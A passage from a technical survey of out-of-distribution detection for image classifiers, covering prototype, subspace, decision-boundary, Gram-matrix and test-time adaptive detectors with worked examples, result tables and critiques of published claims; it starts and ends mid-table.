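|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| CIDER | 90.7% | 94.7% | 73.1% | 80.5% |
| PALM | 93.0% | 98.1% | 76.9% | 93.0% |

On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, both retrained networks did worse than MSP and plain KNN. Perhaps pulling a class's images together also removes the details that distinguish that class from similar unknown classes. With 100 known classes, many unknown classes will resemble a known one.

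PALM's advantage also shrank when the networks started from pretrained weights. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned only the last block of a ResNet-50. PALM had the best average AUROC, at 94.1%, but its FPR95 of 33.2% was slightly worse than the 32.4% of SupCon with Mahalanobis distance.

### Prototypes that appear and disappear

Six prototypes may be too many for a simple class and too few for a varied one. PID, introduced by Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, therefore changes the number of prototypes during training. It splits a prototype in two if the images assigned to it vary more than twice as much as the average for that class's prototypes. It later removes prototypes that lie too close to another class relative to their distance from other prototypes in their own class.

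The method splits a prototype only if its variance exceeds twice the average for its class. This is impossible in a class with one or two prototypes, because neither of two variances can exceed their sum, so only classes with at least three can gain more. In Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the total number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168. If every class kept at least one, at least 32 of the 100 classes ended with exactly one, so the final model gives only limited support to the idea that classes need many prototypes.

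With Mahalanobis distance, PID had an average FPR95 of 25.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 33.4% for PALM in Peng and colleagues' tests and 28.0% in Lu and colleagues'. PID's result is fragile, since changing the splitting threshold from 2.0 to 1.9 raised FPR95 to 36.7%, and changing it to 2.1 raised it to 38.6%. Five increasing values of the removal threshold gave 29.2%, 31.1%, 25.3%, 32.9% and 29.0%. Peng and colleagues call this parameter robust, but the rises and falls look more like variation between runs, with the default setting happening to get the best one.

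On Peng and colleagues' near-OOD sets, PID's average FPR95 was 63.6%, against 66.5% for PALM. Almost all of this lead comes from ImageNet-Resize, where PID had 19.3% and PALM 28.7%. PID is probably detecting resizing artefacts there, since its FPR95 was 68.9% on ImageNet-Fix, a similar set that avoids them. Peng and colleagues instead attribute the result to robustness against extreme changes in style and texture, but ImageNet-Resize consists of shrunken ordinary photographs. With CIFAR-10 as OOD, PID's AUROC was 67.7%, well below MSP's 76.3%.

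Training can also keep some information about distance from the origin. In *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) arrange class prototypes by class hierarchy in hyperbolic space, represented as a ball in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. Prototypes at the same level of the hierarchy are about equally far from the centre, so a feature vector near the centre is almost equally far from all of them and gets a nearly uniform prediction. A detector can therefore recognise an OOD input by its position between classes or near the centre, whereas on a sphere it can only use position between classes.

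### CLIP as a ready-made sphere

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, provides normalised features without retraining. It has an image network and a text network, trained together so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. To build a classifier, a user turns each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and uses the phrase's text vector as the class prototype. This requires the names of the known classes but no labelled images.

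*Maximum concept matching*, which Ming, Cai and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies a softmax to the cosines between the image and the class names and takes the largest probability:

S = max_c exp(cos_c / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cosⱼ / τ).

The softmax matters because some images have fairly high cosines with every class name. Suppose one image has cosines of 0.28, 0.27 and 0.27 with "dog", "car" and "ship", and another has 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. The first image has the higher maximum cosine, although its cosines barely differ between classes. With τ = 1, maximum concept matching scores the second image higher, at 0.351 against 0.336.

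The second image could still be a wolf, since the score only asks whether one known class fits better than the others. Like MSP, it has no probability to assign to "none of these". *Negative-label scoring* adds that option by choosing many words from a large vocabulary that are far in meaning from the known class names. Its score is the share of the softmax that goes to the known classes:

S = Σ_known exp(cosⱼ / τ) / (Σ_known exp(cosⱼ / τ) + Σ_negative exp(cosⱼ / τ)).

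Suppose a photograph of a teapot has a cosine of 0.30 with the negative label "teapot" and at most 0.20 with any known class. At τ = 0.01, the best known class has a weight of at most e⁻¹⁰ relative to "teapot", so the score is close to zero. The wolf is harder to detect because the selection rule is likely to leave out "wolf", which is close in meaning to "dog". Without that label, the photograph may match "dog" better than any negative label. The method should therefore help most with outliers whose names differ clearly from those of the known classes. Some later methods choose or update the labels as test images arrive, which makes them test-time adaptation methods.

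Both scores leave CLIP's weights fixed, so they are post-hoc with respect to CLIP. However, they don't use the features of a user's existing classifier. To monitor a ResNet, for example, the user would have to run CLIP alongside it, and the two networks may make different mistakes.

Comparisons between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier are also uneven because CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned images from the web. These probably include many plants, scenes and textures like those in the standard OOD sets, and possibly some of the same photographs. Such images are outside the chosen classes but may be well inside CLIP's training distribution. Good results on them show that CLIP can recognise familiar things that are missing from a list, which is useful, but they are weak evidence that it would detect something absent from its training data. Testing that would require images CLIP could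 not have seen, such as photographs of objects that did not exist when OpenAI collected the data.

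## Subspaces, feature correlations and distance to the decision boundary

A subspace describes the training features by the directions in which they vary, rather than as a set of points, as prototypes and stored neighbours do. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but across the training images these may vary mainly along a few hundred directions. An unfamiliar image may produce activity outside those directions.

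Such activity can leave the logits unchanged. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, W maps at least 1,048 independent directions to zero, so moving h along any of them changes neither the logits nor any score computed from them, including MSP and energy.

For example, suppose the toy classifier has a third feature with zero weight for every class. Inputs A and C become (3, 1, 0.5) and (3, 3, 0.5), and a new input N has features (3, 1, 2). If the third feature is always near 0.5 or −0.5 in the training data, N is unusual, but it has the same logits as A and the same MSP of 0.98.

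### ViM

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, short for virtual-logit matching, add an extra logit for the part of h outside the main subspace. They first move the origin of feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, so that the logits become W(h − o) and the bias disappears. (With more classes than features, as in a Vision Transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes, this generally holds only approximately.) They then find the D directions that account for most of the squared length of the shifted training features. The residual r is the part of h − o outside those directions, and the virtual logit is

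z₀ = α‖r‖.

The constant α is the average maximum logit on training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones. Wang and colleagues include z₀ in the softmax and use its probability as the OOD score. Reversing the sign and removing the softmax leaves the same ranking:

S = log Σ exp(zₖ) − α‖r‖.

ViM is therefore the energy score minus a penalty of α times the residual. In the toy example, let the subspace be the plane of the first two features. If the average maximum logit is 6 and the average residual is 0.5, then α = 12. A scores 6.02 − 6 = 0.02 and N scores 6.02 − 24 = −17.98, so ViM detects N. But C scores 0.69, higher than A, because it has the same residual and more energy. ViM is likely to miss outliers like C, which lie close to the subspace and produce large logits.

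Training does not determine the common level of the logits, but this level affects both α and the energy. Subtracting 2 from every class's weights for the first two features leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers A's maximum logit from 6 to −2. If A is typical of the training data, α becomes −4, and a larger residual then makes an input look more familiar. In practice, maximum logits are usually positive.

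The main experiment used a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. Two of the four OOD sets, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O, were new to this kind of comparison. OpenImage-O contains 17,632 varied photographs that Wang and colleagues had people check individually, and ImageNet-O contains images chosen because they fool detectors.

| OOD set | Average residual length | AUROC, residual alone | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ViM |
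|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 76.8% | 84.5% | 89.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 80.6% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 81.6% | 63.6% | 83.9% |
| Textures | 8.16 | 97.7% | 81.1% | 98.9% |

ViM averaged 90.9%, while the next best detector, Mahalanobis distance, averaged 86.6%. ViM beat both of its components on every dataset. Its weakest result relative to other detectors was on iNaturalist, where ReAct reached 91.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the small residuals. On a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ViM led Mahalanobis distance by only 0.2 points.

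The residual can also make detection worse. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) reports a lower FPR95 for ViM than for energy on Textures (14.9% against 53.7%), but a higher one on iNaturalist (71.9% against 55.7%) and SUN (81.8% against 59.3%). Liu and Qin copied the energy figures from an earlier paper, so the two networks may differ slightly. The pattern still fits the table above, in which the residual is most useful for textures.

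### NECO and neural collapse

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, measure the part of h inside the subspace as a share of its whole length:

S = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖,

where P projects onto the first d principal directions of the training features. This is the cosine of the angle between h and the subspace. It is 0.99 for both A and C and 0.85 for N. Unlike ViM's residual, it does not change when h doubles in length. For ImageNet networks, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the maximum logit.

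They justify the score with neural collapse, as Kim and Yoon do for MahaVar. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the full pattern in 2020. It appears when training continues well after the network classifies every training image correctly, and it has four parts:

- The features of each class gather tightly around their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron.
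- The last layer's weight vectors line up with these centred class means.
- The classifier increasingly chooses the class with the nearest mean.

The arrangement takes up only C − 1 dimensions, or nine for CIFAR-10. But it describes the training features and does not determine where OOD features will lie. Ben Ammar and colleagues therefore propose a fifth property, that the average feature vector of an OOD dataset becomes perpendicular to every class mean during training. They measured the cosines between these vectors in a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the OOD datasets, and found them close to zero.

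They use these properties to derive a theorem that the average OOD vector has a NECO score of zero. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover individual OOD inputs, whose scores can be far from zero. For example, the vectors (3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 1) each score 0.95, but their average, (0, 0, 1), scores 0.

The proof also uses a false lemma, that perpendicular vectors remain perpendicular after projection onto a subspace. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both project to (1, 0) on the first axis. The theorem doesn't need the lemma if the class means span the chosen subspace, because a vector perpendicular to all of them has no component in that subspace.

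In the experiments, however, the subspaces were much larger than collapse would require. For CIFAR-10, d ranged from 40 to 250, when nine would be enough under collapse. Ben Ammar and colleagues also chose d separately for each OOD test set by minimising FPR95 on that set, which makes the results optimistic. They do report that performance levels off once d is large enough, and they suggest keeping 90% of the ID variance when no outliers are available.

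A comparison with NuSA, an older detector, suggests that NECO doesn't need neural collapse. NuSA measures the cosine between h and the space spanned by the rows of W, which under full collapse would be the same subspace that NECO uses. NECO's AUROC on a ResNet-18, averaged over SVHN and the other CIFAR dataset, was 91.3% with CIFAR-10 as ID, compared with 90.7% for NuSA. With CIFAR-100 as ID, both had 79.4%. Both scores work as long as ID features have a larger share of their length inside the subspace than OOD features do. Neural collapse could produce that difference, but so could any training that leaves ID features concentrated in fewer directions.

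One of the paper's results is hard to explain by collapse. A Vision Transformer trained from scratch classified only 72% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so their features cannot all have clustered tightly around the right class means. Yet the transformer's reported AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 96.0%, while the ResNet-18, with 95.5% accuracy, had 86.6%.

On ImageNet, much of NECO's performance comes from the maximum logit. The table gives average FPR95 over five OOD sets.

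| Network | Subspace ratio alone | Maximum logit alone | Product (NECO) | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 33.8% | 33.1% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| SwinV2 | 62.4% | 67.2% | 59.2% | 69.8% |
| DeiT | 88.8% | 67.5% | 63.9% | 81.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.8% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 76.6% |

As with GradNorm, the product works better than either factor alone. On DeiT, a Vision Transformer trained with a different recipe, the ratio alone gave a result close to the 95% that random scores would give. Ben Ammar and colleagues suspect that this recipe hinders collapse.

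Both subspace detectors should struggle with outliers that use the same features as the training classes. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the residual alone had an AUROC of 46.0%, which is worse than chance. ViM reached 67.6% and NECO 70.3%, both below MSP's 75.4%.

### Kernel PCA

A flat subspace can contain large regions with no training features. Suppose the features lie on a circle of radius 1 in a plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs both dimensions of the plane to describe them, so an outlier at the centre has no residual, even though it is at distance 1 from every training feature.

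*Kernel PCA* applies a nonlinear map to the features and then finds the main directions of the mapped features. With the map (h₁², h₂², √2·h₁h₂), the first two coordinates add up to 1 for every training point and to 0 for the centre, which therefore lies 0.71 from the plane containing the mapped training points. The method would still miss an outlier on the circle.

The method doesn't need to compute the mapped vectors, because their inner product is (h·h′)², a *kernel* that depends only on the original features. An exact implementation compares each test input with stored training features, as KNN does, but an approximate map with a fixed number of outputs avoids these comparisons. Kernel PCA of activations did best in the comparison by Seleznova and colleagues, possibly because it allows for curved structure.

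### Distance to the decision boundary

Liu and Qin's detector, fDBD (fast decision boundary based detector), measures how far h would have to move before the classifier changed its prediction. Let m be the predicted class and c another class. After a move δ, the two classes tie when

(w_m − w_c) · (h + δ) + b_m − b_c = 0,

or equivalently when (w_m − w_c) · δ = −(z_m − z_c). The shortest such move points directly against w_m − w_c, and its length is

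D_c = (z_m − z_c) / ‖w_m − w_c‖.

For input A, the logit gap to class 2 is 4 and the weight difference is (2, −2, 0), so the distance is 4/2.83 = 1.41. The distance to class 3 is 10/3.16 = 3.16. Input C is on the boundary between classes 1 and 2. If it is assigned to class 1, its distances to classes 2 and 3 are 0 and 12/3.16 = 3.79.

D_c is a lower bound, because a third class may score higher at the point where m and c tie. Moving C by 3.79 towards class 3 changes its first two features to (−0.6, 1.8), where class 2 scores highest. The nearest point at which class 3 ties for the highest score is 4.24 away, where both features are zero. The formula is always exact for the nearest boundary, and Liu and Qin measured an average error below 1.5%.

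Features far from the training mean μ tend to be far from the boundaries as well, whether they are ID or OOD. fDBD therefore averages the distances over all the other classes and divides by the distance from the mean:

S = (1/(C − 1)) Σ D_c / ‖h − μ‖.

With μ at the origin, the scores for the three inputs are:

| Score (higher means ID) | A | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 6.02 | 6.69 | 6.02 |
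| ViM | 0.02 | 0.69 | −17.98 |
| NECO, ratio only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| fDBD | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Only fDBD ranks C well below A. It also ranks N below A, because the third feature moves N further from the mean without moving it away from any boundary. Adding the same vector to every row of W doesn't change the differences between rows, so fDBD, unlike energy, doesn't depend on the common level of the logits. However, an outlier far from every boundary still gets a high score. For example, (6, 0, 0) scores 0.83, higher than A.

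If neural collapse were complete and all logits were equal at μ, fDBD would be proportional to the cosine between h − μ and the predicted class's weight vector. It would then be an angular detector that uses the last layer's weights as prototypes.

If the boundaries do not all meet at the mean, dividing by a small distance to the mean can inflate the score. For example, with the third feature ignored and the mean at (2, 2), an input at (2.1, 2) scores 13.5 even though its top classes are almost tied, while A scores only 1.6. Few real features are likely to lie that close to the mean, but being near it can raise a score even if the input is no farther from the boundaries.

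Liu and Qin argue theoretically that, at equal distances from the mean, ID features lie further from the nearest decision boundary than OOD features. They model each class as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, assume the class means are fully collapsed, and count features more than 2σ from every class mean as OOD. But in the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18, a typical sample from such a Gaussian is about 23σ from its own class mean. Nearly all ID features would therefore count as OOD, so we can conclude little about real networks from the argument.

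The experiments are more persuasive. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, fDBD had an average FPR95 of 31.1% over four OOD sets, compared with 32.2% for ViM, 33.7% for KNN and 44.9% for energy. It took 0.53 milliseconds per image, the same as the classifier alone, while KNN took 1.95. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, fDBD averaged 51.2% and energy 58.4%. When SCALE adjusted the activations first, fDBD averaged 20.9%, about the same as energy.

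Dividing by the distance from the mean raised fDBD's average AUROC on ImageNet from 86.5% to 89.3%. The gain was largest on Textures, at 5.3 points, where outliers tended to lie further from the mean than ID images, and only 1.2 points on Places, where outliers tended to lie closer. Averaging over all the boundaries also worked better than using only the nearest one, so the detector relies on more than whether two classes nearly tie.

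### GRAM

ViM, NECO and fDBD all use h, which in a ResNet averages each channel of the last feature map over the image. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, instead compare pairs of channels throughout the network. If F is a layer's feature map, with one row per channel and one column per position, its *Gram matrix* is

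G = FFᵀ.

The entry Gᵢⱼ is the product of the activations of channels i and j, summed over all positions. It is large when both channels respond strongly in the same places.

Suppose a training image has activations (1, 2) in channel 1 and (2, 1) in channel 2 at the same two positions. Then G₁₂ = 1·2 + 2·1 = 4. If an outlier has the same activations in channel 1 but (1, 2) in channel 2, then G₁₂ = 1·1 + 2·2 = 5. Both channels still average 1.5, so if this were the last feature map, the two images would have identical features and logits, and no detector based on h could separate them.

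GRAM also raises the activations to a power p from 1 to 10 before multiplying them, then takes the p-th root of each sum. Higher powers give more weight to strong activations. With p = 2, the two entries become 2.83 and 4.12, so their ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.46.

For each predicted class, GRAM records the minimum m and maximum M of every entry over the training images. A test value v inside the range for its predicted class adds nothing to the score. A value above the maximum adds (v − M)/|M|, and a value below the minimum adds (m − v)/|m|. If G₁₂ ranged from 3 to 4 in training, the outlier's value of 5 adds 0.25. GRAM sums these deviations within each layer, divides each sum by that layer's average on held-out ID images, and adds up the results. A high total indicates OOD, so the sign must be reversed to get a score that is higher for ID inputs.

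In practice, Sastry and Oore use the row sums of G, which changed their results by less than half a point. For a layer with 2,048 channels, this replaces 2.1 million distinct entries with 2,048 sums for each power. Storing the minimum and maximum of each sum for ten powers and 1,000 classes would still take 41 million numbers for that layer.

They tested GRAM on a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with OOD sets such as TinyImageNet and LSUN. They report that, on far-OOD data, it generally matched or beat the best existing detectors, including a Mahalanobis detector that had used OOD samples for training. Krumpl and colleagues later found that GRAM and fDBD were comparatively stable across training recipes.

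A Gram matrix does not record where in the image the channels respond. Rearranging the positions in the same way for every channel leaves G unchanged, which makes it a good description of texture. Deeper layers recover some of the arrangement because they combine neighbouring positions. GRAM should still have difficulty detecting an unknown object whose parts and textures resemble those of the predicted class, since the object's feature correlations may all fall within the usual ranges.

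The ranges can also become too wide, because adding training images can only widen them, and a single unusual image can extend a range a long way. DEEL-AI's *Gram method* documents a software implementation that replaces the minimum and maximum with quantiles, which become more accurate as the training set grows. It reports better detection in experiments that include a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as OOD.

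## Detectors that learn from the test stream

The phrase "test-time" covers three practices. Most detectors described so far score each input alone, including those that perturb the image first, such as ODIN and PRO. Some detectors keep information from earlier test inputs but leave the network fixed, and others use test inputs to update the network's weights.

A detector is fully post-hoc only if it scores each input alone. One that keeps a memory across inputs or updates the weights is doing test-time adaptation, though keeping a memory doesn't change the classifier's predictions. *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024) also lists post-hoc detection and test-time adaptation as separate settings, because adaptation needs access to batches of test data.

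*Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a one-dimensional example to show how outliers in the test stream can improve detection. ID values are centred on 0 and outliers on 2. A cutoff of 1.96, chosen from the ID data alone, misses nearly half of the outliers. Once the detector has estimated roughly where the outliers lie, it can move the cutoff to 1.35, which catches 90% of them and still accepts 91% of ID inputs. Moving the cutoff doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. The methods below are also meant to improve the order.

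### OODD

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, add a dictionary of likely outliers to nearest-neighbour detection. The method works as follows:

1. Before deployment, it takes several random crops of each training image and keeps the one the classifier is most confident about. It stores the features of the most confident half in each class as an ID dictionary.
2. For each test input, it computes S_in, the K-th highest cosine between the input's features and the ID dictionary.
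3. It stores the inputs with the lowest S_in in an OOD dictionary of limited size. When the dictionary is full, a new input replaces the entry with the highest S_in, provided that its own is lower.
4. The final score is S_in minus the fifth-highest cosine with the OOD dictionary. An input that resembles the stored outliers therefore loses points.

The OOD dictionary starts with low-confidence crops of training images, a few of which stay in it permanently. Test inputs arrive in batches of 512, and the likely outliers in a batch enter the dictionary before the batch gets its final scores. An input's score can therefore depend on the other inputs in its batch.

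Entries stay until more unusual inputs replace them. Admission depends on S_in, which uses only training data, so a wrong entry distorts later scores but doesn't make other wrong entries more likely to be admitted.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose a network has three features, and the ID dictionary holds one vector per class, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The OOD dictionary starts empty and can hold two vectors. To keep the arithmetic short, the detector uses the highest cosine similarity in each dictionary and scores each input before deciding whether to store it.

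The first input, E, with features (0.8, 0.6, 0), is an unusual member of a known class. F, with features (0.96, 0.28, 0), is a more typical one. G and H are outliers, with features (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8).

| Input | S_in | Highest cosine with stored outliers | Final score | OOD dictionary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (ID) | 0.80 | none stored | 0.80 | E |
| F (ID) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 | E |
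| G (OOD) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 | E, G |
| F again | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 | E, G |
| H (OOD) | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.04 | G, H |
| F again | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.38 | G, H |

F would score well above G without the memory, but it scores below G because the detector has stored E as an outlier. The error lasts until H replaces E in the memory. If no second outlier arrived, E would stay there indefinitely.

OODD itself uses the fifth-highest cosine, so a single wrong entry has little effect. Five similar wrong entries, such as five dark photographs of the same kind of dog, can have the same effect as E.

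### Fitting a line to the scores

Test-time linear detection keeps even less information about earlier inputs. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced it after noticing that scores such as MSP and energy are roughly linear in the features. The method computes an ordinary score sᵢ for each test input and finds the weights β that minimise

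Σᵢ (sᵢ − hᵢ·β)².

It then replaces each score with h·β. The online version adds each new batch to running sums of hhᵀ and sh, then solves for β again. Fan, Liu and colleagues also describe RTL++, which discards the inputs that fit the line worst, then refits it.

Fitting a line corrects isolated mistakes. If one outlier gets a high MSP while others with similar features get low ones, the line gives it a low score too. But if the classifier is confident on all outliers of some kind, the line reproduces that error.

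The accompanying theorem assumes that the error in each score is independent, which rules out such shared errors. It also requires a large gap between the true scores of ID and OOD inputs. With 12,000 inputs and a 5% chance of failure, the original scores would already rank every input correctly if the gap were ten times the typical error. The theorem's condition for the fitted line is weaker than this only if the features vary in at most two independent directions, so the theorem does little to explain the gains on real networks.

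### AdaNeg

*AdaNeg* (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) adds a memory to CLIP's negative-label scoring, which compares an image with the known class names and with many unrelated words. The memory has several slots for image features under each name and word. AdaNeg stores an image with a clearly low score under the unrelated word it most resembles, and one with a clearly high score under the nearest class name. With the threshold and gap both set to 0.5, it stores only images that score below 0.25 or at least 0.75. When a label's slots are full, it removes the image with the most uncertain prediction.

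For each new image, AdaNeg averages each label's text vector with the image features stored for that label, giving more weight to the features that resemble the new image. It repeats the negative-label calculation with these averages, multiplies the result by a constant, and adds it to the original score.

AdaNeg can make errors in both directions. If a wolf scores high enough for AdaNeg to store it under "dog", later wolves look more familiar. As with OODD, only the original score determines what enters the memory, so such errors don't affect what is stored next.

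On ImageNet, Zhang and Zhang report an FPR95 6.48 points lower than existing methods and an AUROC 2.45 points higher. They start with an empty memory for each OOD dataset, but a deployed detector gets no signal that the kind of outlier has changed. Adding OODD's dictionary to negative-label scoring gave a similar gain, lowering the average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 25.4% to 18.8%. In *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also update the negative words during testing and report a 46% reduction in FPR95, presumably relative.

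### AUTO

*AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) trains the network during testing, one image at a time. It stores one image per class. A test image whose MSP exceeds the training average replaces the stored image of its predicted class. If a test image's MSP is below a second, lower threshold, AUTO treats the image as an outlier and takes two gradient steps on the last block of the network. These steps push the prediction for that image towards uniform while training the network to keep classifying the stored images correctly. The loss also penalises a change in the image's predicted class.

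The lower threshold starts three standard deviations below the average MSP on training images. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the average is 0.998 and the standard deviation is 0.011, so the threshold starts at 0.964. The network classifies only 77.5% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, so many of them probably score below 0.964. The threshold then moves down towards the average score of the flagged images.

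AUTO also uses the updated network to compute the MSP of the next image. An early mistake can therefore affect which images it trains on later, unlike in OODD and AdaNeg.

AUTO needs the stored images. When it trained on the supposed outliers alone, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 65.9% and the average FPR95 was 60.3%. With the stored images and the penalty, accuracy was 77.9% and the average FPR95 was 11.9%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, AUTO reached an FPR95 of 13.5%, compared with 57.5% for energy on the original network. However, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.4%.

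### The gains, and the streams behind them

The table compares FPR95 for the same base score with and without information from the stream.

| Method and base score | ID data | Test inputs | OOD share | Arrival | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OODD dictionary, KNN | ImageNet-200, far-OOD | not stated | not stated | batches of 512 | 30.4% | 21.5% |
| Linear fit, MSP | CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 17% | all at once | 51.4% | 12.3% |
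| Linear fit, MSP | CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 17% | batches of 32 | 51.4% | 15.1% |
| Linear fit, MSP | CIFAR-100 | 12,000 | 17% | batches of 32 | 80.2% | 55.8% |
| AUTO, energy | CIFAR-100 | up to 20,000 | about half | one at a time | 82.7% | 11.9% |

The OODD and linear-fit papers do not state the order of the inputs in these experiments. AUTO's streams mix ID and OOD images.

The OODD row shows the effect of the dictionary entries that come from test inputs. Using a dictionary of only fixed crops raised FPR95 to 37.1%, so the gain comes from the test inputs. On near-OOD data, the complete method sometimes did slightly worse than plain KNN. With CIFAR-10 as ID, for example, its FPR95 was 36.0%, compared with 34.0% for KNN.

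The linear fit does not help every score. It raised ODIN's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 35.8% to 37.9% and lowered its AUROC by nearly five points. On a different CIFAR-10 network, Yang, Zhu and colleagues measured a far-OOD FPR95 of 64.3% for RTL++, much worse than the energy score's 41.7%.

### Rare and varied outliers

All these methods need outliers to recur, because an outlier unlike any other gains nothing from the memory. AUTO's results show how much their share of the stream matters. With Places365 as OOD and CIFAR-100 as ID, the FPR95 was 81.5% without updates. AUTO lowered it to 47.5% when half the stream was OOD but only to 77.8% when a tenth was. On Textures, the two results were 19.1% and 44.9%, down from 78.6%. (Another table in the paper lists a six-set average of 13.1% for a stream that is 90% ID. These two datasets alone would already raise that average above 20%, so the symbol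 probably means the OOD share there.)

OODD's test with the rarest outliers mixed 100 of them with 10,000 ID images, about five outliers per batch. The AUROC settled at a similar level regardless of how the dictionary was initialized, but this comparison does not show whether the dictionary improved on plain KNN. If the dictionary had its usual 2,048 slots, the 100 outliers could fill at most 5% of them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues find that very large dictionaries take in more ID images and detect outliers less well.

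The outliers also need to resemble one another. When a single OOD set came first in the stream, OODD lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 51.8% to 8.1% for SVHN's house numbers, but only from 60.7% to 50.6% for the varied scenes of Places365. AUTO shows the same pattern, with an FPR95 of about 1% on SVHN and 44% to 52% on Places365, depending on the score. On a stream containing both, AUTO's FPR95 was 42.2%, much worse than the average of about 25% when the two were tested separately.

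### When the stream changes

Yang, Zhu and colleagues also ran three OOD sets one after another without emptying the dictionary. FPR95 was lowest for whichever set came first:

| OOD set | No dictionary | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 53.6% | 35.3% | 42.4% | 45.4% |
| Places365 | 60.7% | 50.6% | 53.6% | 58.6% |
| SVHN | 51.8% | 8.1% | 17.8% | 18.7% |

The decline is probably due to old entries, since a new kind of outlier enters the dictionary only if its S_in is low enough to displace them. The dictionary still helped in every position. AUTO adapted well to the one change tested in its paper, from LSUN-Resize to Places365. Its FPR95 on Places365 was 51.8%, about the same as when Places365 was the only OOD set.

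AUTO failed much more severely when Yang, Liang and colleagues replaced the clean ID test images from CIFAR-100 with corrupted versions. Its AUROC fell to 3.2%, compared with 54.3% for MSP, which means that nearly every outlier was scored as more in-distribution than nearly every corrupted image of a known class. AUTO had apparently treated the corrupted images as outliers and trained the network to be uncertain about them. This is useful if the user wants corrupted images flagged, and AUTO separated them from clean ones with an FPR95 of 5.6%. But it is a serious failure in the full-spectrum setting, where corrupted images count as ID.

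A stream of clean ID images alone could cause a milder version of the same problem. OODD would fill its dictionary with the least typical ID images and lower the scores of similar ID images. The linear fit would learn only which features go with low scores among ID inputs. AUROC and FPR95 cannot measure this harm because both need OOD inputs. Measuring it requires the share of ID inputs that a preset threshold rejects, which neither the OODD nor the linear-fit results include.

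Batch size matters too. AUTO works one image at a time, but OODD's experiments always used batches of 512, and the smallest batch for the linear fit was 32. If inputs arrive one at a time, the linear fit has no effect at first, because it can match every original score exactly until there are more inputs than independent directions in the features. Later scores should change little with batch size, because the running sums cover all earlier inputs.

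### Why these results need their own comparison

Fan, Liu and colleagues argue that needing a batch is no disadvantage, since computing FPR95 and AUROC also requires one. But those measures only evaluate existing scores, while the linear fit uses the batch to produce them. Unlike a single-input detector, which has no information about the test outliers, these methods have access to unlabelled examples, usually from one dataset at a time and often in large numbers. A fair comparison would at least fix the length, order and OOD share of the stream, and include streams with few outliers or none.

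The scores also change meaning over time. In the worked stream, F scored 0.02 and later 0.38, although F itself had not changed. AUROC pools such scores as if one fixed detector had produced them, and FPR95 uses a threshold chosen after the whole stream has passed. A user has to choose the threshold earlier, and it may no longer accept 95% of ID inputs once the memory or the network has changed.

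## How benchmarks compare detectors, and how much depends on the dataset

Fixed detectors are easier to compare than detectors that learn from a stream, but only if everyone tests them the same way. Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers on OOD detection and the closely related task of open-set recognition, and found no consistent choice of datasets. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds that researchers prepare images differently and that some report results only for the datasets on which their method does well. To address this, it introduces a shared code library that runs 35 methods on nine fixed benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection.

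### OpenOOD and version 1.5

An OpenOOD benchmark for OOD detection consists of an ID dataset, a network trained on it, and a near and a far group of OOD sets. Version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, has four such benchmarks:

| ID data | Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
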